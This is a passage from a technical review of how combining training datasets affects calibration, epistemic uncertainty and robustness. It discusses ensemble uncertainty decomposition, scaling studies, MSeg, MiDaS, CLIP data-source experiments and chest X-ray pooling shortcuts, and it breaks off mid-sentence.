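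When the classes differed in size instead of label noise, ordinary temperature scaling sometimes had the better overall ECE, even though it worsened calibration on the small classes. Zhao and colleagues explain this with two equally large classes whose predictions fall in the same confidence bin. One class has 52% accuracy and 60% confidence, and the other has 48% accuracy and 40% confidence. Each is off by 8 points, but the bin averages 50% on both measures, so its measured error is zero. Errors on different sources can cancel in the same way, so a composite dataset needs a separate calibration figure for each source.

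## Measurements of how epistemic uncertainty changes as training data grow

Researchers can't observe epistemic uncertainty directly on real data, so they usually test the claim that large composite datasets reduce it by checking whether ensemble disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. Nearly all of these experiments add more data from the same source, so they test the effect of more data but provide little evidence about the effect of combining sources.

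### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Most of the experiments use the same calculation. If $K$ networks give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for one input, then

$$\text{total} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Bigr), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}$$

where $H$ is the entropy, minus the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The epistemic part is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart.

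In the previous section's example, the patients' X-rays look alike at hospitals A and B, but 90% of these patients are ill at A and 50% at B. A network trained only on A's images outputs 0.9, and one trained only on B's outputs 0.5. If both networks train on the pooled images instead, both output 0.7.

| Training | Outputs | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital each | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.881 bits | 0.734 bits | 0.147 bits |
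| Both on the pool | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.881 bits | 0.881 bits | 0 |

Pooling the data leaves total uncertainty unchanged but shifts 0.147 bits of it from epistemic to aleatoric, even though an output of 0.7 is wrong at both hospitals.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, list three properties this measure should have in theory. Its average over a test set should fall as the training set grows. It should rise with the number of parameters, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. It should also be higher on out-of-distribution inputs than on familiar ones. Experiments have confirmed the first property fairly often, but the other two much less reliably.

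### Larger subsets of one dataset

Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* is an early paper arguing that enough data can eliminate epistemic uncertainty. It estimates this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and leaving it on after training makes the predictions vary slightly from pass to pass. Kendall and Gal ran each image through the network 50 times and measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the predictions instead of entropy.

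Kendall and Gal trained one network to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, using the 400 training images of the Make3D dataset, and another to label every pixel of a street scene, using 367 images from CamVid. They then applied both to NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. The units differ between the tasks, so only rows within a task are comparable.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Performance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
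|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | Error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | Half of Make3D | Make3D | Error 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Make3D | Error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | Quarter of Make3D | Indoor scenes | Not reported | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | Not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | Overlap 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
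| Labelling | Half of CamVid | CamVid | Overlap 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | Overlap 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | Quarter of CamVid | Indoor scenes | Not reported | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | Indoor scenes | Not reported | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty about familiar images fell in both tasks as the training data grew, and Kendall and Gal concluded that more data explains epistemic uncertainty away, "but not for out-of-distribution data". The labelling task fits that conclusion, because uncertainty about indoor scenes was slightly higher after training on four times as many street scenes.

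The distance task fits this less well, because epistemic uncertainty about indoor scenes fell by two thirds even though the additional training images came from the same dataset as before. The network may have learned something about distance that also holds indoors, but without error figures for the indoor scenes, we can't tell whether the drop in uncertainty was justified.

### How fast the decline should be

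In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The average of N noisy measurements behaves this way: its variance is the variance of one measurement divided by N. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derive the rate for Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$ and keeps track of every set of weights that is still plausible. For large N,

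$$\text{epistemic}(x) \approx \frac{1}{2N}\, \phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies across the training data. The formula separates the number of examples, N, from their variety, $\Sigma$, and so gives a rough idea of what a second source is worth.

Suppose there are two unrelated features, each with an average of zero. In the first source, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01. For a new input with a value of 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, the product after the fraction is 1/0.01, or 100. If half the examples are replaced with ones from a source where the second feature has a variance of 1, that feature's variance in the pool becomes 0.505 and the product drops to about 2. Epistemic uncertainty about the new input is then about fifty times lower with the same number of examples. Achieving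 the same reduction with data from the first source alone would take about fifty times as many examples.

This strongly supports using varied data, but the formula does not include the labels. Epistemic uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the labels from the two sources agree or conflict, because the model is built on the assumption that one set of weights is right for all the data. A composite dataset with conflicting labelling rules violates that assumption, and the model's epistemic uncertainty does not reveal the conflict.

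The 1/N rate also depends on the parameters having a single best setting. Deep networks have many settings that compute the same function, so the rate may not apply to them. Rosso and colleagues therefore measured the rate. They trained residual networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on up to nine subsets of ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with very small images. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, with ensembles of five or ten networks, and by sampling the weights of the first layers.

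In most settings the results fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Such a line represents a power law, in which multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the uncertainty by the same amount. Four subsets spanning only a factor of four in size are weak evidence for any particular curve, though the ImageNet-32 experiments, with up to 1.2 million images, are more convincing. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets usually leave some epistemic uncertainty. They could not predict the slope, which changed with the network, the dropout rate and the training schedule.

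When Rosso and colleagues trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose rather than fell as the data grew. They guess that the method preserves differences between the dropout passes. The aleatoric part often fell with more data, so it was not truly irreducible. They acknowledge that critics dispute whether the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly.

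They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on distorted pictures and found power-law trends there too. All the added training pictures were undistorted and similar to those the networks had already seen, so disagreement about distorted pictures can change without new distorted examples. Ovadia and colleagues showed that accuracy falls on such pictures, so lower disagreement might mean that the networks give better answers or only that they agree more on wrong ones.

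### When the right probabilities are known

Measuring how wrong a network is, rather than how much it differs from other networks, requires the true probability of each label, which is unknown for real photographs. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated pictures for which it is known. They used normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that can both generate a picture and calculate how probable any given picture is. After training one flow each for cats, dogs and wild animals, they used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability that a picture belongs to each class. They did the same for 1,000 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

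For pictures generated in this way, a classifier's expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p$ is the true set of probabilities and $q$ the classifier's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from using $q$ where $p$ is right. No ensemble is involved, so an error that all networks share still counts. On the animal faces, the aleatoric part was 0.012 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The epistemic part depended on the type of network as well as the amount of data:

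| Network | 100 training pictures | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (residual network) | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B-16 (vision transformer) | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

With 400 times the data, ResNet-18's epistemic error fell by 84%, whereas it would have fallen by 99.75% if it were proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The vision transformer, which was not pretrained, hardly improved after the first few thousand images. In power-law fits, the epistemic error of most of the other networks also fell slowly. Three of them had exponents of about 0.03, so a hundred times as much data removes only about 13% of the epistemic error.

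In Khorasani and colleagues' results for the animal faces, ResNet-18's epistemic error was still twice the aleatoric part at 40,000 pictures, and the transformer's was almost ten times as large. These results do not support their claim that epistemic error keeps shrinking after the total loss has levelled off because the aleatoric part dominates by then.

Calibration error did not closely follow epistemic error. On the animal faces, expected calibration error fell as the data grew, but at a different rate from epistemic error. On the ImageNet pictures, the calibration error of MobileNet-V3, a small network designed for phones, rose sharply between about 2,000 and 10,000 training pictures, along with its loss and epistemic error. All three then resumed their decline. For the other networks, the decline only paused in this range.

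Khorasani and colleagues suggest that MobileNet-V3 overfits the smallest datasets, and that its overconfidence makes its epistemic error look lower than it is until more varied data force the model to reorganise. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because they measure the error against the true probabilities, so confident mistakes should raise it. Whatever the cause, the spike shows that adding data from the same source can temporarily worsen calibration.

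Khorasani and colleagues' classifier needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy when they added the ImageNet pictures with the highest exact epistemic uncertainty than when they added those with the highest entropy. Selecting for high entropy also picks out ambiguous pictures, and a network learns little from them. The result supports the idea that examples from poorly covered regions help more than additional examples in general, although developers with real photographs have no exact values to use for selection. The pictures are also smoother than real ones, so the results carry over only if smoothness doesn't affect how networks learn.

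### Disagreement that falls for the wrong reason

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. As they added data, epistemic uncertainty rose until the training set reached about 1,000 images, then fell. With very little data, the networks were least accurate but disagreed less than networks trained on more data. Their uncertainty was also about equal for images the ensemble classified correctly and incorrectly, so it did not help identify errors.

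They then varied the size of simpler, fully connected networks and the amount of training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, although theory predicts that it should rise. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, where it should be highest. They call this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The larger networks were somewhat more accurate than the smaller ones, so they were not failing in any obvious way.

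The hole affects out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Fellaji and Pennerath used epistemic uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. This worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. Large networks trained on little data did worse than guessing, because their predictions differed less from one another on the house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 pictures. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath have no explanation for that. So adding data to a small network could lower epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs, as expected, but leave it even lower on unfamiliar ones.

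Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible reason why epistemic uncertainty collapses in large networks. For example, separately trained networks might give "cat" an average probability of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between networks. If the networks vary independently and we average their probabilities in groups of 25, the standard deviation between groups is 0.2/√25 = 0.04. The groups agree much more closely than the individual networks did, although no network has received new data.

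Kirsch proposes that a large network behaves like such a group because it contains many smaller networks whose predictions it averages. He found the collapse in ensembles of ensembles and in wider versions of simple networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Splitting a large network into smaller sub-models brought the disagreement back, which is good evidence that averaging had hidden it.

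*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* supports this mathematically for random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns. When these models have more parameters than training examples, the variance between ensemble members measures how much predictions would be expected to change if the model were larger, not uncertainty in any conventional sense.

Overconfidence can also make epistemic uncertainty look smaller than it is. For a network that chooses between two classes, an approximation given by Rosso and colleagues relates disagreement in the final probability $\pi$ to disagreement in the score behind it:

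$$\text{variance of } \pi \approx [\pi(1-\pi)]^2 \times \text{variance of the score}$$

At a probability of 0.5, the factor in front is 0.0625. At 0.99, it is 0.0001, so the same variance in the scores produces over 600 times less variance in the probabilities. Training with cross-entropy tends to drive scores apart, as explained earlier. Doubling the scores quadruples their variance, but if the probability was 0.9, the factor becomes more than fifty times smaller. An ensemble can therefore appear to have less epistemic uncertainty because its members have all become more confident, whether or not they are right.

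### Visible and invisible uncertainty

An ensemble reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how much that leaves out. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average loss of the models in an ensemble, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ the loss that would remain with perfect knowledge. Then

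$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is the improvement from combining the models. It is zero when the models all agree, even if they are all wrong. The invisible part is the error the models share, for instance because they are all too small to represent the right answer. The whole difference can be treated as epistemic uncertainty only if the models are well calibrated, and these roughly are.

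In one case, three models with 1.28 billion parameters each had an average loss of 0.505 nats per byte of text, and their combined prediction had a loss of 0.492. Nobody knows $E$, but it cannot exceed 0.334, the lowest loss any model has achieved on the same text, so the epistemic part is at least 0.171. The visible part is the difference between the average and combined losses, which is 0.013, or 0.020 after a correction for having only three models. The corrected figure is at most 12% of the epistemic part. Across the models Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared this way, the visible share was between 5% and 15%.

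Visible uncertainty fell slowly with model size, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.20 for publicly available models, so a model ten times as large has 24% to 37% less of it. Invisible uncertainty fell faster, with exponents between 0.24 and 0.33. These results are more reassuring than the collapse described by Kirsch and by Fellaji and Pennerath, because the larger language models disagreed less but their total epistemic error fell even more. The visible share would shrink with size only if $E$ were below roughly 0.2, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.26 or more.

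Disagreement also remained useful for finding where a model predicts poorly. For the largest pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, it explained 54% of the variation in how far predictions were from those of a much stronger model, while a single model's entropy explained 10%. In small models that read text one byte at a time, however, entropy was the better indicator.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own models to study the effect of the amount of data, because public models rarely come in versions trained to completion on several amounts of data. Their byte-level models had at most 170 million parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a single collection of educational web pages. Beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter, the uncertainty visible as disagreement between models changed little. Within this range, such disagreement is therefore a poor indicator of what more data from one source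 achieves.

For this reason, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reinterpret the power laws that Rosso and colleagues found as describing only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The objection seems right, since the entropy formula measures only differences between predictions. It means the measurements cannot be used to predict when a network will have learned all it can from the data, though it doesn't make them wrong.

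### Fine-tuned models with a shared past

The same distinction helps explain an odd result for Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned it on increasingly large subsets of two text datasets, one of which consisted of pairs of questions from Quora. Epistemic uncertainty stayed flat. They think Phi-2 had already been pretrained on so much data that a little more made no difference.

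The method used by Rosso and colleagues could hardly have detected much epistemic uncertainty, so their result gives little support to the hope that broad pretraining removes it. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and they estimated uncertainty only from how far those additional weights could plausibly vary. Every version of the model therefore had the same pretrained weights and shared any errors in them.

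Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much shared training reduces disagreement between models. They trained several byte-level models as one for part of the run, then separately on the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted law, models that separate halfway through show about 63% less disagreement than fully independent models. When the models separated late in training and continued only with LoRA, disagreement was smaller by a further factor of two to four. A flat or low uncertainty estimate from a fine-tuned model is therefore compatible with a great deal of epistemic uncertainty left over from pretraining.

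### One web source and a composite corpus

The public DataDecide models allow a comparison between a single source and a composite dataset. The Allen Institute for AI released them to study how the choice of data affects training. They include one family trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and another trained on Dolma, which combines web text with books, code and other sources. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared three models from each family at four sizes, with the same number of training steps, on web pages from August 2026. Loss and visible uncertainty are in nats per byte.

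| Parameters | Loss, C4 | Loss, Dolma | Visible uncertainty, C4 | Visible uncertainty, Dolma | Difference in visible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 million | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.0273 | 0.0268 | −2% |
| 372 million | 0.573 | 0.570 | 0.0247 | 0.0235 | −5% |
| 598 million | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.0243 | 0.0230 | −5% |
| 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.0208 | 0.0198 | −5% |

The models trained on the composite corpus disagreed slightly less at every size. At the three larger sizes they also predicted the text slightly better, so their lower disagreement there is unlikely to be only a collapse toward the same predictions. The test pages were ordinary web text, cleaned in much the same way as C4, so the comparison if anything put Dolma at a disadvantage.

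The comparison does not establish that the number of sources caused the gain, because Dolma and C4 also differ in how their makers selected and cleaned the text. C4 is a single source only in the sense that one group collected it in one way, since its pages come from a huge number of websites. The comparison also includes only one corpus of each kind, with three models per size, and a difference of 2% to 5% could have several causes. Isolating the effect of combining sources would require adding them one at a time while keeping the total amount of text constant.

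A test on books gives weak evidence that the coverage of the training data matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had the models predict the next token after increasingly long passages of a book. With more context, disagreement rose slightly among the largest C4 models and fell slightly among the Dolma models. Dolma contains books, so its models were probably trained on similarly long passages. They might also have been trained on the test books themselves, because the overlap with the training data is unknown.

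The largest Dolma model was also slightly better calibrated than the largest C4 model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to each model's probabilities on some texts and measured how much these lowered the loss on others. A larger reduction means that the original probabilities were worse. Adjusting every token separately lowered the loss by 0.00118 bits per byte for the C4 model and 0.00021 bits per byte for the Dolma model, both less than 0.2% of the loss. Fitting a single temperature barely lowered the loss of either model, so there was hardly any general overconfidence on this text for a composite corpus to reduce.

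## Experiments comparing combined datasets with single ones

The most direct test of a composite dataset is to train one network on a single source and another of the same design on several, then compare the two on the same test data. Researchers have done this with street scenes, X-rays, hospital records and captioned photographs. Most measured accuracy, and their results conflict. A few measured calibration too, mostly in small experiments.

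### Seven datasets with one set of labels

MSeg is a composite dataset for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of a photograph with what it shows, such as road or person. Lambert and colleagues built it from two datasets of everyday scenes (COCO and ADE20K), four of driving (Mapillary, IDD, BDD and Cityscapes) and one of indoor scenes (SUN RGB-D).

These datasets use different classes. COCO and ADE20K have a single class for people, whereas Mapillary has separate ones for bicyclists, motorcyclists, other riders and everyone else. Simply pooling the seven datasets gives 316 classes, even after merging those with synonymous names. A cyclist is then labeled "person" in one source and "bicyclist" in another. According to the mixture formula, the best a network can do is divide its probability between the two labels or work out which source the image came from.

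Lambert and colleagues reduced the 316 classes to 194 by merging some and splitting others. Merging takes little work but loses detail. For example, eight Mapillary classes, including "bike lane" and "pothole", became "road". Splitting keeps the detail, but someone has to look at every object with the old label. They split 31 classes and paid online workers to sort 221,323 masks, or outlined regions, into the finer classes. Five workers classified each batch, the majority decided, and at least a tenth of the tasks had known answers to catch careless work. The relabelling took more than 1.34 years of annotators' time.

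During training, every batch contained the same number of images from each source. COCO has 123,287 images and Cityscapes has 3,475, so each Cityscapes image appeared about 35 times as often as each COCO image.

Lambert and colleagues then tested the network on six datasets that had contributed no training images. They scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divided the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to the class by the number that either assigned to it, then averaged the results over the classes. The harmonic mean in the last row of the table gives extra weight to low scores, so a network has to do reasonably well on all six datasets for its harmonic mean to be high.

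| Test data | Trained on COCO | Trained on ADE20K | Trained on Mapillary | Naive merge of all seven | MSeg classes, no relabelling | MSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (everyday) | 73.7 | 34.6 | 22.0 | 51.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| Context (everyday) | 43.1 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| CamVid (driving) | 56.6 | 53.5 | 82.5 | 56.2 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| WildDash (driving) | 38.9 | 37.0 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
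| KITTI (driving) | 48.2 | 44.3 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| ScanNet (indoor) | 33.9 | 43.8 | 2.1 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 46.0 | 37.1 | 9.2 | 44.5 | 58.0 | 59.0 |

MSeg scored 59.0, compared with 46.0 for COCO, the best single source. The naive merge used the same images as MSeg but kept the original classes, and it scored only 44.5. Reconciling the labels therefore added 14.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the shared set of classes, since relabelling the masks added just one point, mostly on indoor scenes.

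The 14.5-point difference may overstate how much consistent labels helped. When Lambert and colleagues scored the naive merge, they matched test classes to training classes only if the names were identical, so some sensible answers probably counted as wrong. In an extended 2021 version of the paper, they report a lower score of 33.1 for the naive merge, mainly because its VOC score is 17.8 instead of 51.9. The scores for MSeg (59.2) and COCO (45.8) hardly changed. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but in both versions the naive merge scores far below MSeg and no better than COCO alone.

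Much of MSeg's lead over COCO comes from not having to choose a source. Picking the best single-source network for each test dataset would give a harmonic mean of 57.5, only 1.5 points below MSeg. MSeg did clearly better than the best single-source network on WildDash and ScanNet, but almost five points worse on KITTI, where the best was trained on Mapillary alone. Combining sources is still useful because developers rarely know in advance which one will match their users' pictures.

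Combining also had a small cost on the sources' own test images, at least in the 2020 paper:

| Test images from | 2020: that source alone | 2020: MSeg | 2021: that source alone | 2021: MSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 52.6 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| ADE20K | 45.3 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Mapillary | 53.2 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| IDD | 64.8 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| BDD | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
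| Cityscapes | 77.6 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| SUN RGB-D | 43.9 | 46.1 | 43.0 | 50.3 |

On five of the seven source datasets, the 2020 MSeg model scored between 1.3 and 4 points lower than a model trained on that dataset alone. The 2021 version scored lower only on COCO, and it scored up to seven points higher on the smaller datasets.

Lambert and colleagues also compared plain mixing with two specialised algorithms, MGDA and CCSA, using three of the sources at low resolution. MGDA optimises for a compromise at which no source's loss can fall without another's rising. CCSA trains the network to represent objects of the same class in the same way across sources. Plain mixing had a harmonic mean of 48.7, compared with 46.1 for MGDA and 39.7 for CCSA.

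The main text of both versions of the MSeg paper measures accuracy, not calibration. Mean IoU depends only on which class gets the highest probability at each pixel, so two networks can have the same score even if one is 60% confident everywhere and the other is 99.9% confident. MSeg is good evidence for the accuracy claim but does not test the calibration claim.

### Depth measured on different scales

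In some tasks the labels are numbers, and their units differ between datasets. In *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019) trained a network called MiDaS to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is. Some of their training datasets record depth in metres. Others derive it from collections of tourist photographs, which show the shape of a scene but not its size. Depth derived from 3D films also has an unknown zero point.

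Ranftl and colleagues' solution was to make the loss ignore these differences. The network predicts disparity, which is large for near points and small for distant ones. Before comparing its predictions $d_i$ with the recorded values, the loss function rescales both in the same way:

$$\hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i - t}{s}, \qquad t = \text{median}(d), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |d_i - t|$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels. If the network predicts 10, 12 and 14 for three points and the dataset records 1, 2 and 3, both become −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the loss is zero. Like merging classes in MSeg, this discards the part of the labels on which the sources conflict. As a result, the network can tell that one object is nearer than another, but not how many metres away either one is.

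Ranftl and colleagues started from a network trained on ReDWeb, a carefully selected set of only 3,600 pictures. Further training on any one of four larger datasets made it 10% to 21% worse on average across six unseen test datasets. The largest of the four, with 1.5 million images, did the most damage. Training on the same datasets together with ReDWeb improved it:

| Training sources | Improvement, plain mixing | Improvement, MGDA |
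|---|---|---|
| ReDWeb and an indoor dataset | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| The same, plus 3D films | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| The same, plus tourist photographs | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| The same, plus stereo videos from the web | 19.5% | 22.4% |

With plain mixing, adding the 3D films made the average slightly worse, and most of the benefit came from the first added source. MGDA did better than plain mixing with three or more sources, but it did worse in MSeg, so neither method is reliably better. MiDaS outputs a depth without a probability, so these results don't measure calibration.

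### Captioned photographs from the web

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million web images to match images with their captions. It can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, and it loses much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier networks. A typical network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet drops about 12 points, to about 63%, on ImageNetV2, a later dataset that closely follows ImageNet's design, while CLIP drops about 6 points.

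Researchers call this advantage effective robustness. They fit a curve $\beta$ to the accuracies of ordinary ImageNet networks, so that it predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new network $f$ is how far it lies above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\bigr)$$

A network with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of about 6 points.

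*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage: the size of the training set, its content, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and CLIP's loss function. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with these captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, so captions alone did not explain CLIP's advantage. They also replaced the captions of 15 million other Flickr pictures with class labels and matched CLIP-style training without any language model. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

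Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training images are the main cause. Their experiments clearly show that the choice of images matters, but they did not vary the number of sources, and collections can differ in many ways besides diversity.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested combinations of datasets in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions and settings.

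One experiment combined 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of general web images. The resulting model's effective robustness lay between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, and changing the proportions shifted it smoothly between those two levels. Using all 30 million images still gave an intermediate result, as did mixing more sources. Averaging the scores of two models, each trained on one source, had nearly the same effect as training one model on both.

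Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which each source teaches the classifier a direction, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. Training on both teaches it the weighted average $\bar\theta$. When accuracies are plotted on a suitable scale, models trained on the same data fall on a line with slope

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}}, \bar\theta)\;\rho_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{reference}}, \bar\theta)\;\rho_{\text{reference}}}$$

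The two cosines measure how well the learned direction fits each test, and each $\rho$ measures how easy the corresponding test is. The average direction lies between $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the slope also lies between the slopes of the two sources. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

These results conflict with MSeg less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues compare the mixture with the best source for each test, and MSeg also fell short of the best source on three of its six tests. Effective robustness also excludes gains from higher general accuracy, which the MSeg scores include. A mixture with intermediate robustness on every test may still be a sensible choice if no source is best on all of them. But for a developer who knows what users' pictures will look like, adding a poorly matched source can do harm. Nguyen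 and colleagues advise testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones.

### A second hospital

In the experiments so far, the test data came from somewhere other than the training sources. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that adding data from one of the places where a network will be tested often fails to improve it, even though improvement should be easier in this case. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital, and nine labels such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from two, then tested each network on new patients from both hospitals.

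Average accuracy can hide a serious failure in a small group, so the researchers divided the test patients into four groups (ill and healthy patients at each hospital) and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding data from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. When they kept the total number of X-rays constant, the share rose to 51%.

They attribute this to a shortcut created by pooling the datasets. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.0% of the X-rays in the CheXpert collection but in only 1.2% of those in PadChest. In the combined data, the hospital is therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, although it does not help distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Networks can also recognise the hospital very easily. From the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray, a network could tell two of the collections from the other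 two with 99.6% accuracy. Even networks trained only to detect disease learned features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

If a network uses this shortcut for edema, it should become more accurate on ill patients from CheXpert and healthy ones from PadChest, and less accurate on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital's data did harm. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding a hospital's data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see and the network relies more on other clues.

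This loss of accuracy does not imply worse calibration. Suppose an X-ray has features that triple the odds of edema. If the hospital's edema rate is 26.0%, the correct probability is 51%, and if the rate is 1.2%, it is about 4%. A network that gives these two answers can be perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. But if it classifies a patient as ill only above 50%, it will miss every PadChest patient with edema whose X-ray has these features, and worst-group accuracy will fall. The probabilities become wrong when the network applies one hospital's disease rate to a third hospital whose X-rays look similar.

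Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by dropping healthy patients from the dataset of the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. In the 47 settings where pooling had been harmful, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool 45 times, but only 33 of those 45 balanced pools did better than data from a single hospital. In the 61 settings where pooling had already helped, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because it discards data. Balancing could also damage calibration, which they did not measure. A network trained on a version of PadChest with 26% edema would give probabilities far too high for PadChest's real patients, unless the developer corrected them afterwards.

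### Choosing which data to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to predict whether adding another hospital's data will help. Their models predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using records from the first 24 hours. They took 1,500 training patients from each of 12 hospitals and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. With logistic regression, adding one hospital's data changed the AUC at the original hospital by between −0.01 and +0.08.

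They describe two opposing effects. More examples reduce the errors that come from having too little data. But if the new patients are unlike those at the original hospital, they also move the training data away from the data the model will meet in use. In the simplest version of their account, with $n_1$ patients from the first source out of $n$ in total, the distance between training and test data is

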